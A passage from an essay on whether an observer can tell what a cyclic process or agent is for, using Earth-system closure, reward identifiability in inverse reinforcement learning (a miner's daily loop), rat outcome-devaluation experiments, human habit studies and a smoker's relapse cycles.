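*Closure of Constraints in the Earth System* (2026) argues that it is misleading to use single cycles, such as the water cycle, as examples of merely physical circles. No single cycle has closure, but the Earth's biogeochemical cycles, which carry elements such as carbon and nitrogen between living things, air, water and rock, may have it together. The carbon and nitrogen cycles, for example, would not run as they do without each other. Plants take carbon from the air with an enzyme that contains nitrogen, and many of the microbes that take nitrogen from the air live on carbon compounds that plants have made.

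The preprint's main example is the Quaternary, the geological period covering roughly the last 2.6 million years, which it treats as a stable state of this organisation. Ice sheets have advanced and retreated many times in that period. If the planet did have an end of its own, that end would presumably be to keep the whole organisation going, rather than to produce either the ice ages or the warm periods between them.

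Moreno, El-Hani and Saborido (2026), in *From geochemical to biogeochemical cycles*, reach a similar position from the history of life. They propose that small closed systems appeared first and sometimes stabilised larger networks, which gradually turned lifeless chemical cycles into cycles that depend on organisms. They also offer criteria for distinguishing closure from mere feedback. The theory needs them because almost everything on the Earth's surface affects almost everything else, so someone hoping to find a goal there could mistake feedback for closure.

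Even if the Earth does have closure, Bich's later condition, regulation, might rule out a goal. He notes that other theorists have argued for closure in ecosystems but not for regulation, and he leaves open whether an ecosystem could regulate itself. The same doubt applies to the Earth. Rocks and oceans respond to changes in the climate, but regulation in Bich's sense would require some part of the Earth to adjust the other constraints, as a kinase adjusts enzymes, in a way that keeps the whole system going.

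If cells, bodies and perhaps planets all have closure, an observer also has to decide which loop to study, and the loops' ends can conflict. A badly damaged cell in an animal's body often takes itself apart in an orderly way, using enzymes it already holds in an inactive form. This closely regulated process kills the cell, so it makes sense as a means to the body's survival but not to the cell's own. A biologist can establish this without preferring bodies to cells, but the question "What is this process for?" has no single answer until someone specifies whether they mean for the cell or for the body.

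## A three-stage loop worked out: what behaviour reveals about reward

The miner is the only agent in this example, so the observer doesn't have to choose between a cell and a body, and the question is what the miner wants. His routine is also small enough to work through with exact numbers, so we can see how much of the answer his behaviour contains and how much the observer has to add.

In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of an ideal controller could recover the costs it was built to minimise. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem back to Kalman and solves it exactly for several kinds of agent.

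### The model

The standard model of an agent making repeated choices is a Markov decision process. It has five parts, which for the miner are these:

- The states are A (the start of the shift), B (suppertime), C (bedtime) and a final state in which he has left the camp.
- The actions at A, B and C are to carry on or to leave for good.
- The transitions are the rules for which state follows which. Carrying on takes him from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. (In other models, transitions can involve chance.)
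- The reward function scores each step. The step from A to B is the shift itself, the step from B to C is the meal, and the step from C to A is the night's sleep.
- The discount factor, γ, is 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine-tenths of a reward now.

The observer knows all of this except the reward function.

Suppose the meal gives the miner a reward of 1 and everything else, including leaving, gives him 0. The value of a stage is the total discounted reward he can expect from that stage onwards. If he carries on, the three values depend on one another:

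V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × V(C), V(C) = 0.9 × V(A), V(A) = 0.9 × V(B).

Putting the last two equations into the first gives V(B) = 1 + 0.729 × V(B), so V(B) is 1/0.271, or 3.69. V(A) is then 3.32 and V(C) is 2.99. Leaving is worth 0, so he carries on at every stage.

The observer sees only that he carries on. He would also carry on if the reward of 1 came from the shift or from the night's sleep, because staying would still be worth more than leaving at every stage. The observer can't rule out a constant reward either, since it fits anything a perfect planner does.

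### Moving the reward

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a systematic way to move reward around without changing the best behaviour, now known as potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with Φ equal to 0 in a final state. Then replace the reward r for going from s to the next state s′ with

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms give the agent γΦ(s′) on reaching s′ and subtract Φ(s′) one step later, when the agent moves on. Discounted back one step, the subtraction equals γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Over a whole history, only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot affect.

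Setting Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else moves the miner's reward from the meal to the shift. The shift now earns 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the meal earns 1 − 1 = 0. If he leaves from B at suppertime, he loses 1, because the reward he received in advance is still taken back.

| | Reward on the meal | Reward on the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Shift (A to B) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Meal (B to C) | 1 | 0 |
| Night's sleep (C to A) | 0 | 0 |
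| Leaving from A or C | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving from B | 0 | −1 |
| Value of A, B, C | 3.32, 3.69, 2.99 | 3.32, 2.69, 2.99 |
| Carrying on beats leaving by | 3.32, 3.69, 2.99 | 3.32, 3.69, 2.99 |

The miner prefers to go round in both cases, and by the same margins. Setting Φ(C) = −1.11 and Φ = 0 elsewhere puts a reward of 1.11 on the night's sleep instead, and adds a bonus of 1.11 for leaving at bedtime. So any of the three stages could still be his goal.

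A perfect planner's behaviour reveals even less about its reward than the table suggests. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave optimal behaviour unchanged, and potential shaping is only a small part of them. In the loop, for example, we can put 0.9 on the shift and drop the penalty for leaving at suppertime. Carrying on from B then beats leaving by 2.69 instead of 3.69, but the behaviour of an agent who always takes the better option doesn't reveal the margin.

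### One free number for each stage

Agents who sometimes take the worse option are more informative, provided that they do so less often when more is at stake. In one common model of such an agent, the odds of carrying on rather than leaving are *e* to the power of the margin between them, where *e* is about 2.72. With the margins in the table, the miner would leave on 3.5% of the occasions when he starts a shift, 2.4% of suppertimes and 4.8% of bedtimes. (We can imagine a long line of identical miners, since each can leave only once.)

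These rates show that the miner does not value everything equally, because if he did, he would leave half the time. For a noisy agent like this, a constant reward explains only aimless behaviour. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that the old example of a constant reward has given people the false impression that no reward function is ever identifiable.

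The rates do not distinguish between the two columns of the table, however, because the margins are the same in both. Cao and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. They study an agent who gets a small bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, which also makes it choose noisily. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and λ is the size of the bonus, then for any values v(s) that we care to assign to the states, exactly one reward function fits:

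f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state).

The observer can choose any value for each stage and always find a reward function that gives those values and produces exactly the same behaviour, so one number per stage remains free. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The miner's reward function has six unknown numbers, one for carrying on and one for leaving at each of three stages, but the observer has only three leaving rates to work from, so three numbers remain free.

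Skalse and colleagues showed that the agent with the bonus and the agent in the simpler model leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward. According to Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved an equivalent result in 2002 for models in which people's choices look random because the observer can't see all their reasons.

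More data would not help. Cao and colleagues used a computer program to search for a reward function, given the exact transitions and policy of an agent with ten states and five actions. From six random starting points, it found reward functions that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true one.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward for one action in each state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action was replacement, whose cost the model took as given. Kang sets out the proof that this is enough to determine every other reward. In the miner's case, the obvious action to choose is leaving. If leaving is worth 0 at every stage, then the margins are simply the values of the stages, and we can read off the rewards:

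- shift: 3.32 − 0.9 × 3.69 = 0
- meal: 3.69 − 0.9 × 2.99 = 1
- night's sleep: 2.99 − 0.9 × 3.32 = 0

If leaving at suppertime carries a penalty of 1, perhaps because he would have to walk past the cook, then the value of B is 2.69, and the same calculation assigns 0.9 to the shift and 0 to the meal.

Kang calls the declaration a normalisation, meaning that it fixes where the scale starts without limiting which preferences the model can represent. It may be harmless for predicting what the miner will do next, but it decides which stage has the reward. An observer who sets the cost of leaving to 0 for convenience has unknowingly assigned the reward to the meal. That choice is a claim about what leaving is like for the miner at different times of day, which the observer could investigate, for instance by finding out how he gets on with the cook. It isn't a prior value judgement, because the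 observer hasn't ranked the meal above the shift.

Other assumptions can also determine the answer and be just as easy to miss. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect treat the agent as short-sighted, as if all later stages were worth the same to it. An observer who assumed this would take the margins themselves for rewards, and conclude that the shift gives the miner 3.32 more than leaving, the meal 3.69 and the night 2.99. The miner would seem to enjoy all three stages almost equally, although he is in fact waiting for the meal.

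### When the clock decides

Suppose now that the miner can't leave and can make only small choices, such as whether to dig in the left or right tunnel. Whatever he chooses, he eats supper after his shift and then goes to bed.

His choices may show that he prefers the left tunnel, but not whether he prefers supper to work. Cao and colleagues' proof takes only a few lines. Suppose we add 1 to every reward he can get at A, in either tunnel, and subtract 1/0.9, or 1.11, from every reward he can get at B. Each day he gains 1 at A and loses 1.11 one step later. Discounted to the time of the gain, that loss is worth 1, so the changes cancel. If the record begins at suppertime, he takes one loss without the earlier gain, but he takes it whatever he does. He can't get the gain sooner or avoid the loss, so his choices stay the same.

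This argument works for any process in which the stage depends only on time. It supports step 4 of the argument about cycles, that the order of events does not determine the goal, and adds that the agent's choices along the way do not determine it either. Even a lifetime of observing the miner dig would not show whether he hates the work and cares only about his supper.

Cao and colleagues draw a general condition from the proof. An observer watching from a given starting state can work out an unchanging reward function only if there is some moment at which the agent could be in any of the states, depending on its choices and on luck. A strict loop never meets this condition, because a miner who starts at A can be only at A after three steps, only at B after four, and so on. Kim and colleagues use a closely related condition, called coverability, and mention a similar failure, in which an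 agent can reach some places only after an odd number of steps and others only after an even number.

### A day off, or a skipped supper

If the miner can change the timing, his choices reveal much more. Suppose he can take a day off at A, which means staying there for one step. Suppose also that his contract ends after three steps, that the observer knows what he gets at the end (say, nothing), and that each activity gives the same reward whenever he does it. The observer can then work backwards from the end of the contract.

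1. With one step left, he chooses between a shift and a day off, and how often he picks each shows how much better one is than the other.
2. With two steps left, choosing the shift also brings a meal. The observer already knows how the shift compares with a day off, so any further difference in his choices shows what the meal is worth.
3. With three steps left, choosing the shift brings a meal and a night's sleep, so his choices show what the night is worth.

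This determines all four rewards up to a single constant added to all of them. Cao and colleagues prove this for any loop that has no chance events and lets the agent wait at the starting state, provided the contract is at least one step longer than the journey to the farthest state. Here that means at least three steps.

The timing can also change without waiting if two loops through the starting state have lengths with no common factor other than 1 and the contract is long enough. With two letters swapped, Cao and colleagues' example is the miner's loop with the option of skipping supper. The full loop takes three steps, and the loop without supper takes two, so in six steps he can complete either two full days or three days without supper. If he prefers the full days, two suppers are worth more to him than an extra shift and an extra night. Routes that end at other stages supply the remaining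 comparisons, and a seven-step contract is long enough to include all the comparisons the observer needs. An alternative loop of six steps would not have helped, because after any multiple of three steps he would be back in phase with the original routine.

Kim and colleagues explain why such comparisons work. If there are no chance events and no discounting, the probability that a noisy agent of this kind follows a given route is proportional to *e* to the power of the route's total reward. A route that is 2.72 times as common as another therefore has a total reward one unit higher. An observer can always learn these totals from behaviour, but can work out what each step contributes only if the available routes differ enough, and a strict loop has only one route.

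These results depend on three assumptions besides the variable timing, and none of them ranks the meal above the shift.

The observer can get three separate measurements only if the contract ends. Otherwise, the miner faces the same choice every time he reaches A and takes a day off at the same rate, so the observer gets only one. Whether a contract ends is a matter of fact, so this condition doesn't require a value judgement.

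The rewards must not change over time. If supper could be worth 1 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, each new day would add unknowns, and some of the numbers would again be free to vary. Assuming constant rewards is a claim about the miner's psychology, and it may be false if the canteen serves the same stew every night and the miner tires of it.

The observer must also know what the miner gets at the end of the contract, and this assumption comes closest to a value judgement. If the miner minded being sent home at suppertime more than at bedtime, that difference could act as Φ and hide which stage was rewarded. An observer who assumes that all stages are equally good to finish on has compared them in one respect. But that comparison is about the miner's preferences, which the observer could ask him about, not the observer's own.

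### Rewards that belong to places

Even without a deadline, the observer can limit the form of the reward by assuming that it depends only on the stage the miner is at, not on what he does there. For example, suppertime might give him 1 whether he then eats or packs his bag. This assumption rules out the shift column of the table, where the reward for carrying on from B differs from the reward for leaving.

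Cao and colleagues give an exact test for this case, again for processes without chance events. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The observer can identify the reward, up to a constant, if and only if all the states are linked. In the loop with an exit, the miner can go from each stage to the next stage or the exit. This links every stage to the exit, so his leaving rates determine the reward. In the strict loop no two stages are linked. A day off at A would link only A and B, so reward could still move between suppertime and bedtime.

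Kang stresses that requiring the reward to depend only on the state is a real restriction, and that methods which appear to find the reward without help may rely on it. Adversarial IRL, a popular method, trains a program to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and is meant to split what the program learns into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that this split is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, there are no chance events, the states are well enough connected, and training has fully converged.

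Another kind of restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of features that the observer lists in advance, such as hours worked and meals eaten. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that for such rewards the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of recorded histories, so four times as many histories cut it to about a quarter. But their measure of error largely discounts differences that behaviour hardly reveals. The result therefore describes how fast an observer can learn what behaviour does reveal about the weights. The choice of features may already have settled the rest, since a list that includes meals but not shifts rules out the possibility that the miner enjoys his work.

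### A second miner, or a second camp

The observer can also observe a second agent. Cao and colleagues proved that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors is usually enough to identify that function up to a constant. In the loop with an exit, their condition holds for any two different discount factors.

This works because potential shaping depends on the discount factor. The advance and its repayment cancel when γ is 0.9, but not for a less patient miner. Suppose the second miner's discount factor is 0.5. If the meal has a reward of 1 and leaving has a reward of 0, he will leave at the start of 36% of his shifts. If the shift has a reward of 0.9 and leaving at suppertime has a reward of −1, he will leave at the start of only 26%. The two columns of the table therefore predict different behaviour for him, although they could not be distinguished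 from any record of the patient miner.

When Cao and colleagues also gave their program the policy of a second agent, whose discount factor was 0.25 rather than the first agent's 0.95, it consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as before.

Observing a second miner does not help in the strict loop, because when neither miner can leave or change the timing, their behaviour reveals nothing about how either of them ranks the stages. Cao and colleagues' theorem therefore applies only to pairs of problems that they call value-distinguishing, which means roughly that any change to the values would show up in at least one of the two sets of behaviour.

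The observer must also know that the two miners want the same things. This is a strong assumption when the observer is still trying to discover their desires, but it isn't a judgement that one stage is better than another. The observer could know that the miners have identical tastes without knowing what those tastes are.

The same theorem covers one agent in two environments. Suppose the canteen closes, and the shift leads straight to bed. A miner who was there for the meal now gets nothing from staying, and leaves half the time. A miner who got 0.9 from the shift itself still gets it, and leaves at the start of fewer than 1% of his shifts. Closing the canteen lets us tell the two columns of the table apart, provided the 0.9 is for doing the shift.

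However, it doesn't identify the whole reward function. Another miner might get 0.9 from the shift, 0.9 from the meal and −1 from the night, and lose 1 by leaving at suppertime or bedtime. He would behave exactly like the miner who cares only about the meal, both before and after the canteen closed. The two camps are not different enough to be value-distinguishing, so the observer would have to change something else as well.

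*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how an observer who can change the world at will could infer the rewards of a perfectly rational agent, provided those rewards depend only on the state. First, the observer finds the best and worst states by building environments in which the agent chooses between staying in one state for ever and moving to another. For the miner, these might be permanent supper and a permanent shift. Next, the observer offers the miner a choice between permanent sleep and a gamble between the best and worst states, and varies the odds until the miner is indifferent. If he is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the shift, sleep scores 0.7 on a scale where the shift is 0 and supper is 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each environment can test many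 states at once and each round halves the remaining uncertainty.

The procedure doesn't settle which units to use for reward or whether the miner has preferences at all. The units don't matter, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The miner might also have no preferences and have made all these choices by accident. An observer who dismisses that possibility assumes that the miner has some goal, without assuming which goal it is.

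More modest experiments also help. In simulations of an agent in a maze of 100 squares, with rewards between 0 and 10, the best of many estimates from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. The method did better when the observer could move the walls and watch again. For instance, if an agent always walks to one square, a single maze may not show whether it also likes a square it passes on the way. Making the favourite square much farther away can reveal this, because the agent may then settle for the nearer one.

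### Asking for comparisons

Skalse and colleagues also analysed what an observer could learn by asking people for comparisons instead of watching them act. Comparing complete histories that begin at the same stage leaves much of the ambiguity. If every history begins at A, moving reward between the shift and the meal with Φ(B) = 1 does not change any history's total, because Φ(A) is still 0. The two columns of the table therefore represent the same preferences about how the miner's life at the camp should go.

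Comparisons of fragments are much more informative. We might ask the miner whether he would rather have one shift or one meal, with nothing before or after. If his answers are noisy in the way the model assumes, and we can ask often enough, they determine the reward for every possible step. The noise helps because someone who is nearly indifferent will often contradict himself, which shows how close the options are. A perfectly consistent miner would reveal the order of his preferences but less about their strength.

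Given these results, whether the original question has an answer depends on what "reward" means. If a reward function only summarises someone's preferences between whole lives, then the meal and shift columns describe the same preferences, and it makes no sense to ask which is correct. If reward stands for something that happens to the miner at a particular time, such as enjoyment, then there is a fact about whether he gets it at supper or at work. His comparisons of fragments would be evidence of which it is, as long as he can imagine a meal without thinking of the work that usually earns it. On either view, the miner makes the value judgement and the observer only has to record it.

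### When it matters which reward is right

In many applications the ambiguity does no harm. If someone wants a machine to reproduce the miner's routine in the same camp with the same discount factor, either column will do. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by comparing the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. An application that needs only the best policy in an unchanged environment can tolerate nearly all the ambiguity left by noisy behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise distinguishes imitating an agent, which doesn't require knowing its true motives, from trying to understand what it wants, which does.

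Even this reassurance depends on the assumption that each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same fraction. Much behavioural research suggests that people instead discount steeply at first and more slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. With a discount of 1/(1 + t) for a reward t steps away, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising. Skalse and Abate proved that, for agents who discount in such ways, behaviour generally does not reveal enough about the reward function to work out even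 the best policy for the same environment.

A changed environment can also lead to wrong predictions about ordinary discounters. Suppose the mining company plans to close the canteen and wants to know how many miners will leave. An adviser who has settled on the shift column, and takes it to mean that the miners enjoy their work, will predict that almost all will stay. But if they were there for the meals, half of them will leave at the first opportunity.

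The adviser has misread the column, though. In the formula for potential shaping, the 0.9 is a reward for moving from the shift to supper, not for doing the shift. A shift that leads straight to bed earns 0 + 0.9 × Φ(C) − Φ(A), which is 0. So anyone who applies the formula to the new step will predict the same departures as someone who believes the meal is what is rewarded. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, provided the discount factor stays the same and the rewards follow the formula.

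But the miner's past behaviour gives no reason to apply the formula to a step he has never taken. Before the canteen closed, no shift ever led straight to bed, so a reward function that gives such a shift 100, or −100, fits the old record as well as one that gives it 0. Skalse and colleagues proved a strong version of this result for rewards that may depend on where a step leads. Wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones, one can choose any expected rewards for the agent's actions and find a reward function that produces them and still fits all the old behaviour. The company cannot tell from its records whether the miner will stay without a further assumption about how his tastes carry over to new situations.

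## The rat at the lever: finding a goal by changing one stage

The mining company could spoil the suppers instead of closing the canteen, and see whether the miners still turned up for their shifts. Psychologists have run a version of this experiment on rats for more than forty years.

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat eats it and goes back to the lever. Most people watching would say that the rat presses in order to eat. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats in the 1890s as they learned to escape from boxes, would have disagreed. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) explains that Thorndike thought a satisfying result strengthens the link between a situation and an action, but that the animal learns nothing about the result itself. On this view, the sight of the lever triggers the press because food followed earlier presses, and the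 rat isn't trying to get food.

Psychologists call behaviour of Thorndike's kind a habit. They contrast it with goal-directed action, which depends on the animal knowing what the action brings and wanting it at the time. A rat with a habit and a rat with a goal both press, eat and press again, so we can't tell them apart by watching an ordinary session. We also can't rule out the stranger possibility that the rat eats to keep up its strength for pressing.

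### Spoiling the food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test that can distinguish between these possibilities. Psychologists now call it outcome devaluation, and it has three steps.

1. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food. This gives the rat a chance to learn what pressing brings. Without that knowledge, a change in the food could not affect its pressing.
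2. Somewhere with no lever, the rat eats the same food and then receives a mild toxin that makes it feel sick, until it is reluctant to eat the food at all. If the rat fell ill at the lever instead, it might come to dislike the lever or the chamber, and would then press less whatever it thought of the food.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any food. If the food did arrive, each press would have an unpleasant result, and this would weaken even a habit in the way Thorndike described.

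By the third step the rat has learned in one place that pressing the lever brings pellets, and in another that the pellets are disgusting. It has never pressed the lever and received a disgusting pellet. If it presses less from the start of the test, it has apparently combined the two facts. A rat acting from habit would keep pressing as before, because nothing has weakened the link between the lever and the press.

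Illness might also make a rat press less simply by leaving it listless. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes the usual precaution, in which half of the animals go through the same procedure with a food they never worked for. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla used a stricter comparison in 1985. According to Blaisdell, their rats learned to earn two foods, pellets and a sugar solution, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. The experimenters then paired one food with the toxin. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food but not on the other, and a listless rat would have no reason to cut back on only one.

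Adams and Dickinson found that their rats, too, pressed less once the food had become unpleasant. In 1982 Adams reported that this depended on the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. An observer would probably have thought the rats in the second group wanted the food more, since they had worked for it much longer.

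Newer studies confirm the first half of this result more clearly than the second. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice with limited training had 45 minutes to fill up on a flavoured liquid before each test. They pressed the lever less after drinking the flavour they had earned by pressing it than after drinking a different one, although they drank similar amounts of both.

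But long training does not always produce a habit. Rats that can choose between two actions may stay goal-directed no matter how long they train. The rate of reward also seems to matter. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), extensively trained rats still responded to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15 seconds. The faster schedule also gave the rats more food in total, which could have contributed to the difference in the first of the paper's two experiments.

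Experimenters can also keep the food the same and change what the action leads to, as in the earlier suggestion of serving the miner his supper whether or not he has worked. Blaisdell describes a 1979 experiment in which a tone signalled food, but approaching the food tray during the tone cancelled the delivery. The rats still learned to approach the tray, and they kept doing so even though it lost them the food they looked as if they were trying to get.

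### Worth to whom?

These experimenters only had to change what the food was worth to the rat and see whether its pressing changed too. They didn't have to think the food was good. An experimenter who found the pellets revolting would count the same number of presses as one who didn't.

The rat must also learn that the food's value has changed. Blaisdell reports that in most experiments devaluation reduces pressing only if the rat has tasted the food again since it became unpleasant, and attributes some of Adams's early failures to omitting this step. An experimenter who has just given the toxin already knows that the food has lost its appeal, but pressing doesn't fall until the rat learns this too, so the result depends on the rat's value judgement.

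Devaluation also shows which stage is the goal, without the observer's judgement that step 5 calls for. If the rat ate in order to press, spoiling the taste of the food would give it no reason to press less, at least until it grew weak. In another version of the test, rats are offered large amounts of the food in their home cages, and they eat their fill even though there is no lever. So pressing depends on how much the rat values the food, but eating doesn't seem to depend on having a lever to press.

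The experiment still needs one assumption about worth. A rat could be like Armstrong and Mindermann's contrary agent, which reliably does the opposite of what would suit it. It would press the lever because it hated the pellets, and it would press less after the toxin if sickness had made the pellets more attractive. To exclude this rat, the experimenter must assume that sickness puts rats off their food, or that rats generally go after what they want. Like the assumptions that would help with the miner, neither ranks one stage above another.

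The experimenter also needs to know what the animal believes. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. The training and the second tasting are meant to establish the rat's beliefs by teaching it what pressing brings and what the food is now like. This has turned out to be harder with people.

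### People who keep pressing

Practice ought to turn people's actions into habits too, but for years only one experiment had shown this with the devaluation test. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 on 31 people who pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn M&Ms or corn chips. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it stopped being pleasant. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

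De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failures to produce a similar effect in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each wrist's signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. On average, the students cut their responses to that wrist's signal by 74%, and to the other wrist's by only 2%. The extra practice made no clear difference, nor did extra practice at avoiding loud noises or earning pictures of coins.

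The last two experiments copied Tricomi's as closely as possible, though without the scanner.

| | Participants | Average presses, one day | Average presses, three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 64 | 1,897 | 8,642 |
| Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 | 11,407 |

In both cities people pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, and the three-day groups cut back about as much as the one-day groups. De Wit and colleagues warn that training for more than three days might have produced a habit, citing a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one.

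Two later teams, one working at several sites and the other using a scanner, also found that training made no difference. But most of their participants hardly cut back, even after a single day of training, so the teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of those people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they won while they were full, so they may have been collecting food for later. Others may not have eaten enough to stop wanting the snack, or may have pressed because they were bored.

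To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth cash, until one of the two began to cost them money instead. After that, 71 students cut back sharply, and most of the others cut back a little. Sharp cuts were more common after three days of training (40 of 52 students) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what habit formation would predict. Students who still rated the costly picture as fairly pleasant tended to cut back least, and snack ratings in the two earlier studies showed the same pattern. These correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so still wanting the reward probably doesn't explain all the persistent pressing.

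*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) reports the most encouraging result for human habits. Players could open a phone game whenever they liked and dig for gold worth real money, at a small cost per visit. On day 3 for some players and day 10 for others, the warehouse filled up, so they could not keep any more gold they found that day. Players with more days of practice reduced their visits by less. But a separate index of each player's sensitivity to the change was almost the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45), which weakens the evidence. The study also required at least five visits a day, and Gera and colleagues suspect that some players with short training paid for pointless visits to stay in the game.

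Habits show up more reliably when people have no time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, whose participants learned which response went with each of four signals, in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the signals. Participants with more practice gave the old response more often, but only when they had to answer quickly. So a person may well have a habit but override it when there is time, as in most devaluation tests. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a version of the other standard test in which responding prevents the reward, as the rats' approaches to the tray did, and it did not reveal habits either.

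### Beyond the food

An experimenter has to decide which stage to change, and a wrong choice can be misleading. The people who were saving snacks for later had a goal, but filling them up did not change what the snacks would be worth to them the next day, so their pressing looked like habit. In general, behaviour will seem to have no goal if the experimenter has not thought of the goal it serves.

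Experimenters may try food first because they assume that food is worth having, and a defender of the argument about cycles could say that the method therefore still depends on a value judgement. But the test can show that food isn't the goal, as it would if spoiling the food made no difference to how much a rat pressed when it had only recently learned to. A prior value judgement in the sense of step 5 picks the end by itself, and no result could count against it.

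A clear fall in pressing shows that the rat presses for something about the food that sickness or a full stomach can take away, but not that food is its final end. The rat might eat to relieve hunger, for the pleasant taste, or both. Further experiments can narrow this down. In one that Blaisdell describes, two levers earned the same carbohydrate solution, one flavoured with salt and the other with lemon. After drinking one flavour freely for an hour, rats pressed less for that flavour than for the other. They can't have been working only for calories, since both levers supplied the same kind.

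An experimenter could then ask what the taste is for, but at some point the rat's behaviour would provide no further evidence. A biologist might add that rats like such tastes because ancestors that liked them left more descendants, but leaving more descendants would be a function of the liking and not necessarily a goal of the rat.

Changing the food does not change what the rat with 500 rewarded presses does. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test defines habit and goal-directed control as opposites, so someone who keeps responding may have a strong habit or merely weak goal-directed control. If the rat is acting from habit, it may have no present goal. But the habit exists because pressing used to bring food, so getting food could be the function of the press even if the rat no longer wants the food, just as warming eggs is the function of a hen's sitting.

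For rats that do respond to devaluation, the argument about cycles fails, because the experimenter can learn that they press in order to eat without first judging eating to be better. The argument is stronger when an observer can only watch, provided nothing disturbs the cycle. If a batch of pellets went bad and the rats fell ill in their home cages, the observer could compare their pressing before and after. Without such an accident, the first four steps of the argument still hold, but the fifth fails because the observer needs to see what happens when the food changes, and an opinion about whether eating is worthwhile would not replace that evidence.

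## The smoker who quits and relapses: which stage shows what a person wants?

A woman smokes twenty cigarettes a day. After a winter of coughing she regrets it, throws the packet away and tells her friends she has quit. She craves cigarettes badly for a week and occasionally after that. A month later she accepts one at a party, and by the weekend she is back to twenty a day. The following winter she regrets it again.

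Whether an observer thinks the smoker wants to smoke or to stop depends on whether they meet her at the party or on the morning she throws the packet away. Her own account of what she wants also changes as she quits and relapses, whereas the miner would presumably give the same account of his supper at any hour.

The test that worked on rats doesn't show which stage reveals what a smoker wants. A higher price makes cigarettes less attractive, somewhat as sickness did with the pellets, and the economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi estimated that a 10% rise in price cuts smoking in the United States by about 6%. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, they also found that people smoke less after a state passes a tax increase but before it takes effect. Like the rats that pressed less without ever earning a disgusting pellet, these smokers responded to something they had not yet experienced.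 So they don't smoke purely from habit; they weigh cigarettes against other things. But a person could do that whether she was content to smoke or longing to stop.

### One plan, or a plan that keeps failing?

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addicts can be rational, meaning they follow a consistent plan to get as much as possible out of their lives. In this theory, past smoking forms a stock that grows with every cigarette and shrinks with time. A larger stock makes the smoker's life worse overall but makes the next cigarette more welcome. She knows this, and smokes only when the pleasure outweighs the later harm.

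The theory of rational addiction can explain why someone quits abruptly, but repeated quitting and relapse are harder to explain. In *Cyclical Consumption Patterns and Rational Addiction*, Dockner and Feichtinger (1991) proved that if each product builds up only one stock, a rational consumer's consumption steadily rises or steadily falls and never cycles. For a cycle to occur, the same product must build up two stocks with opposite effects.

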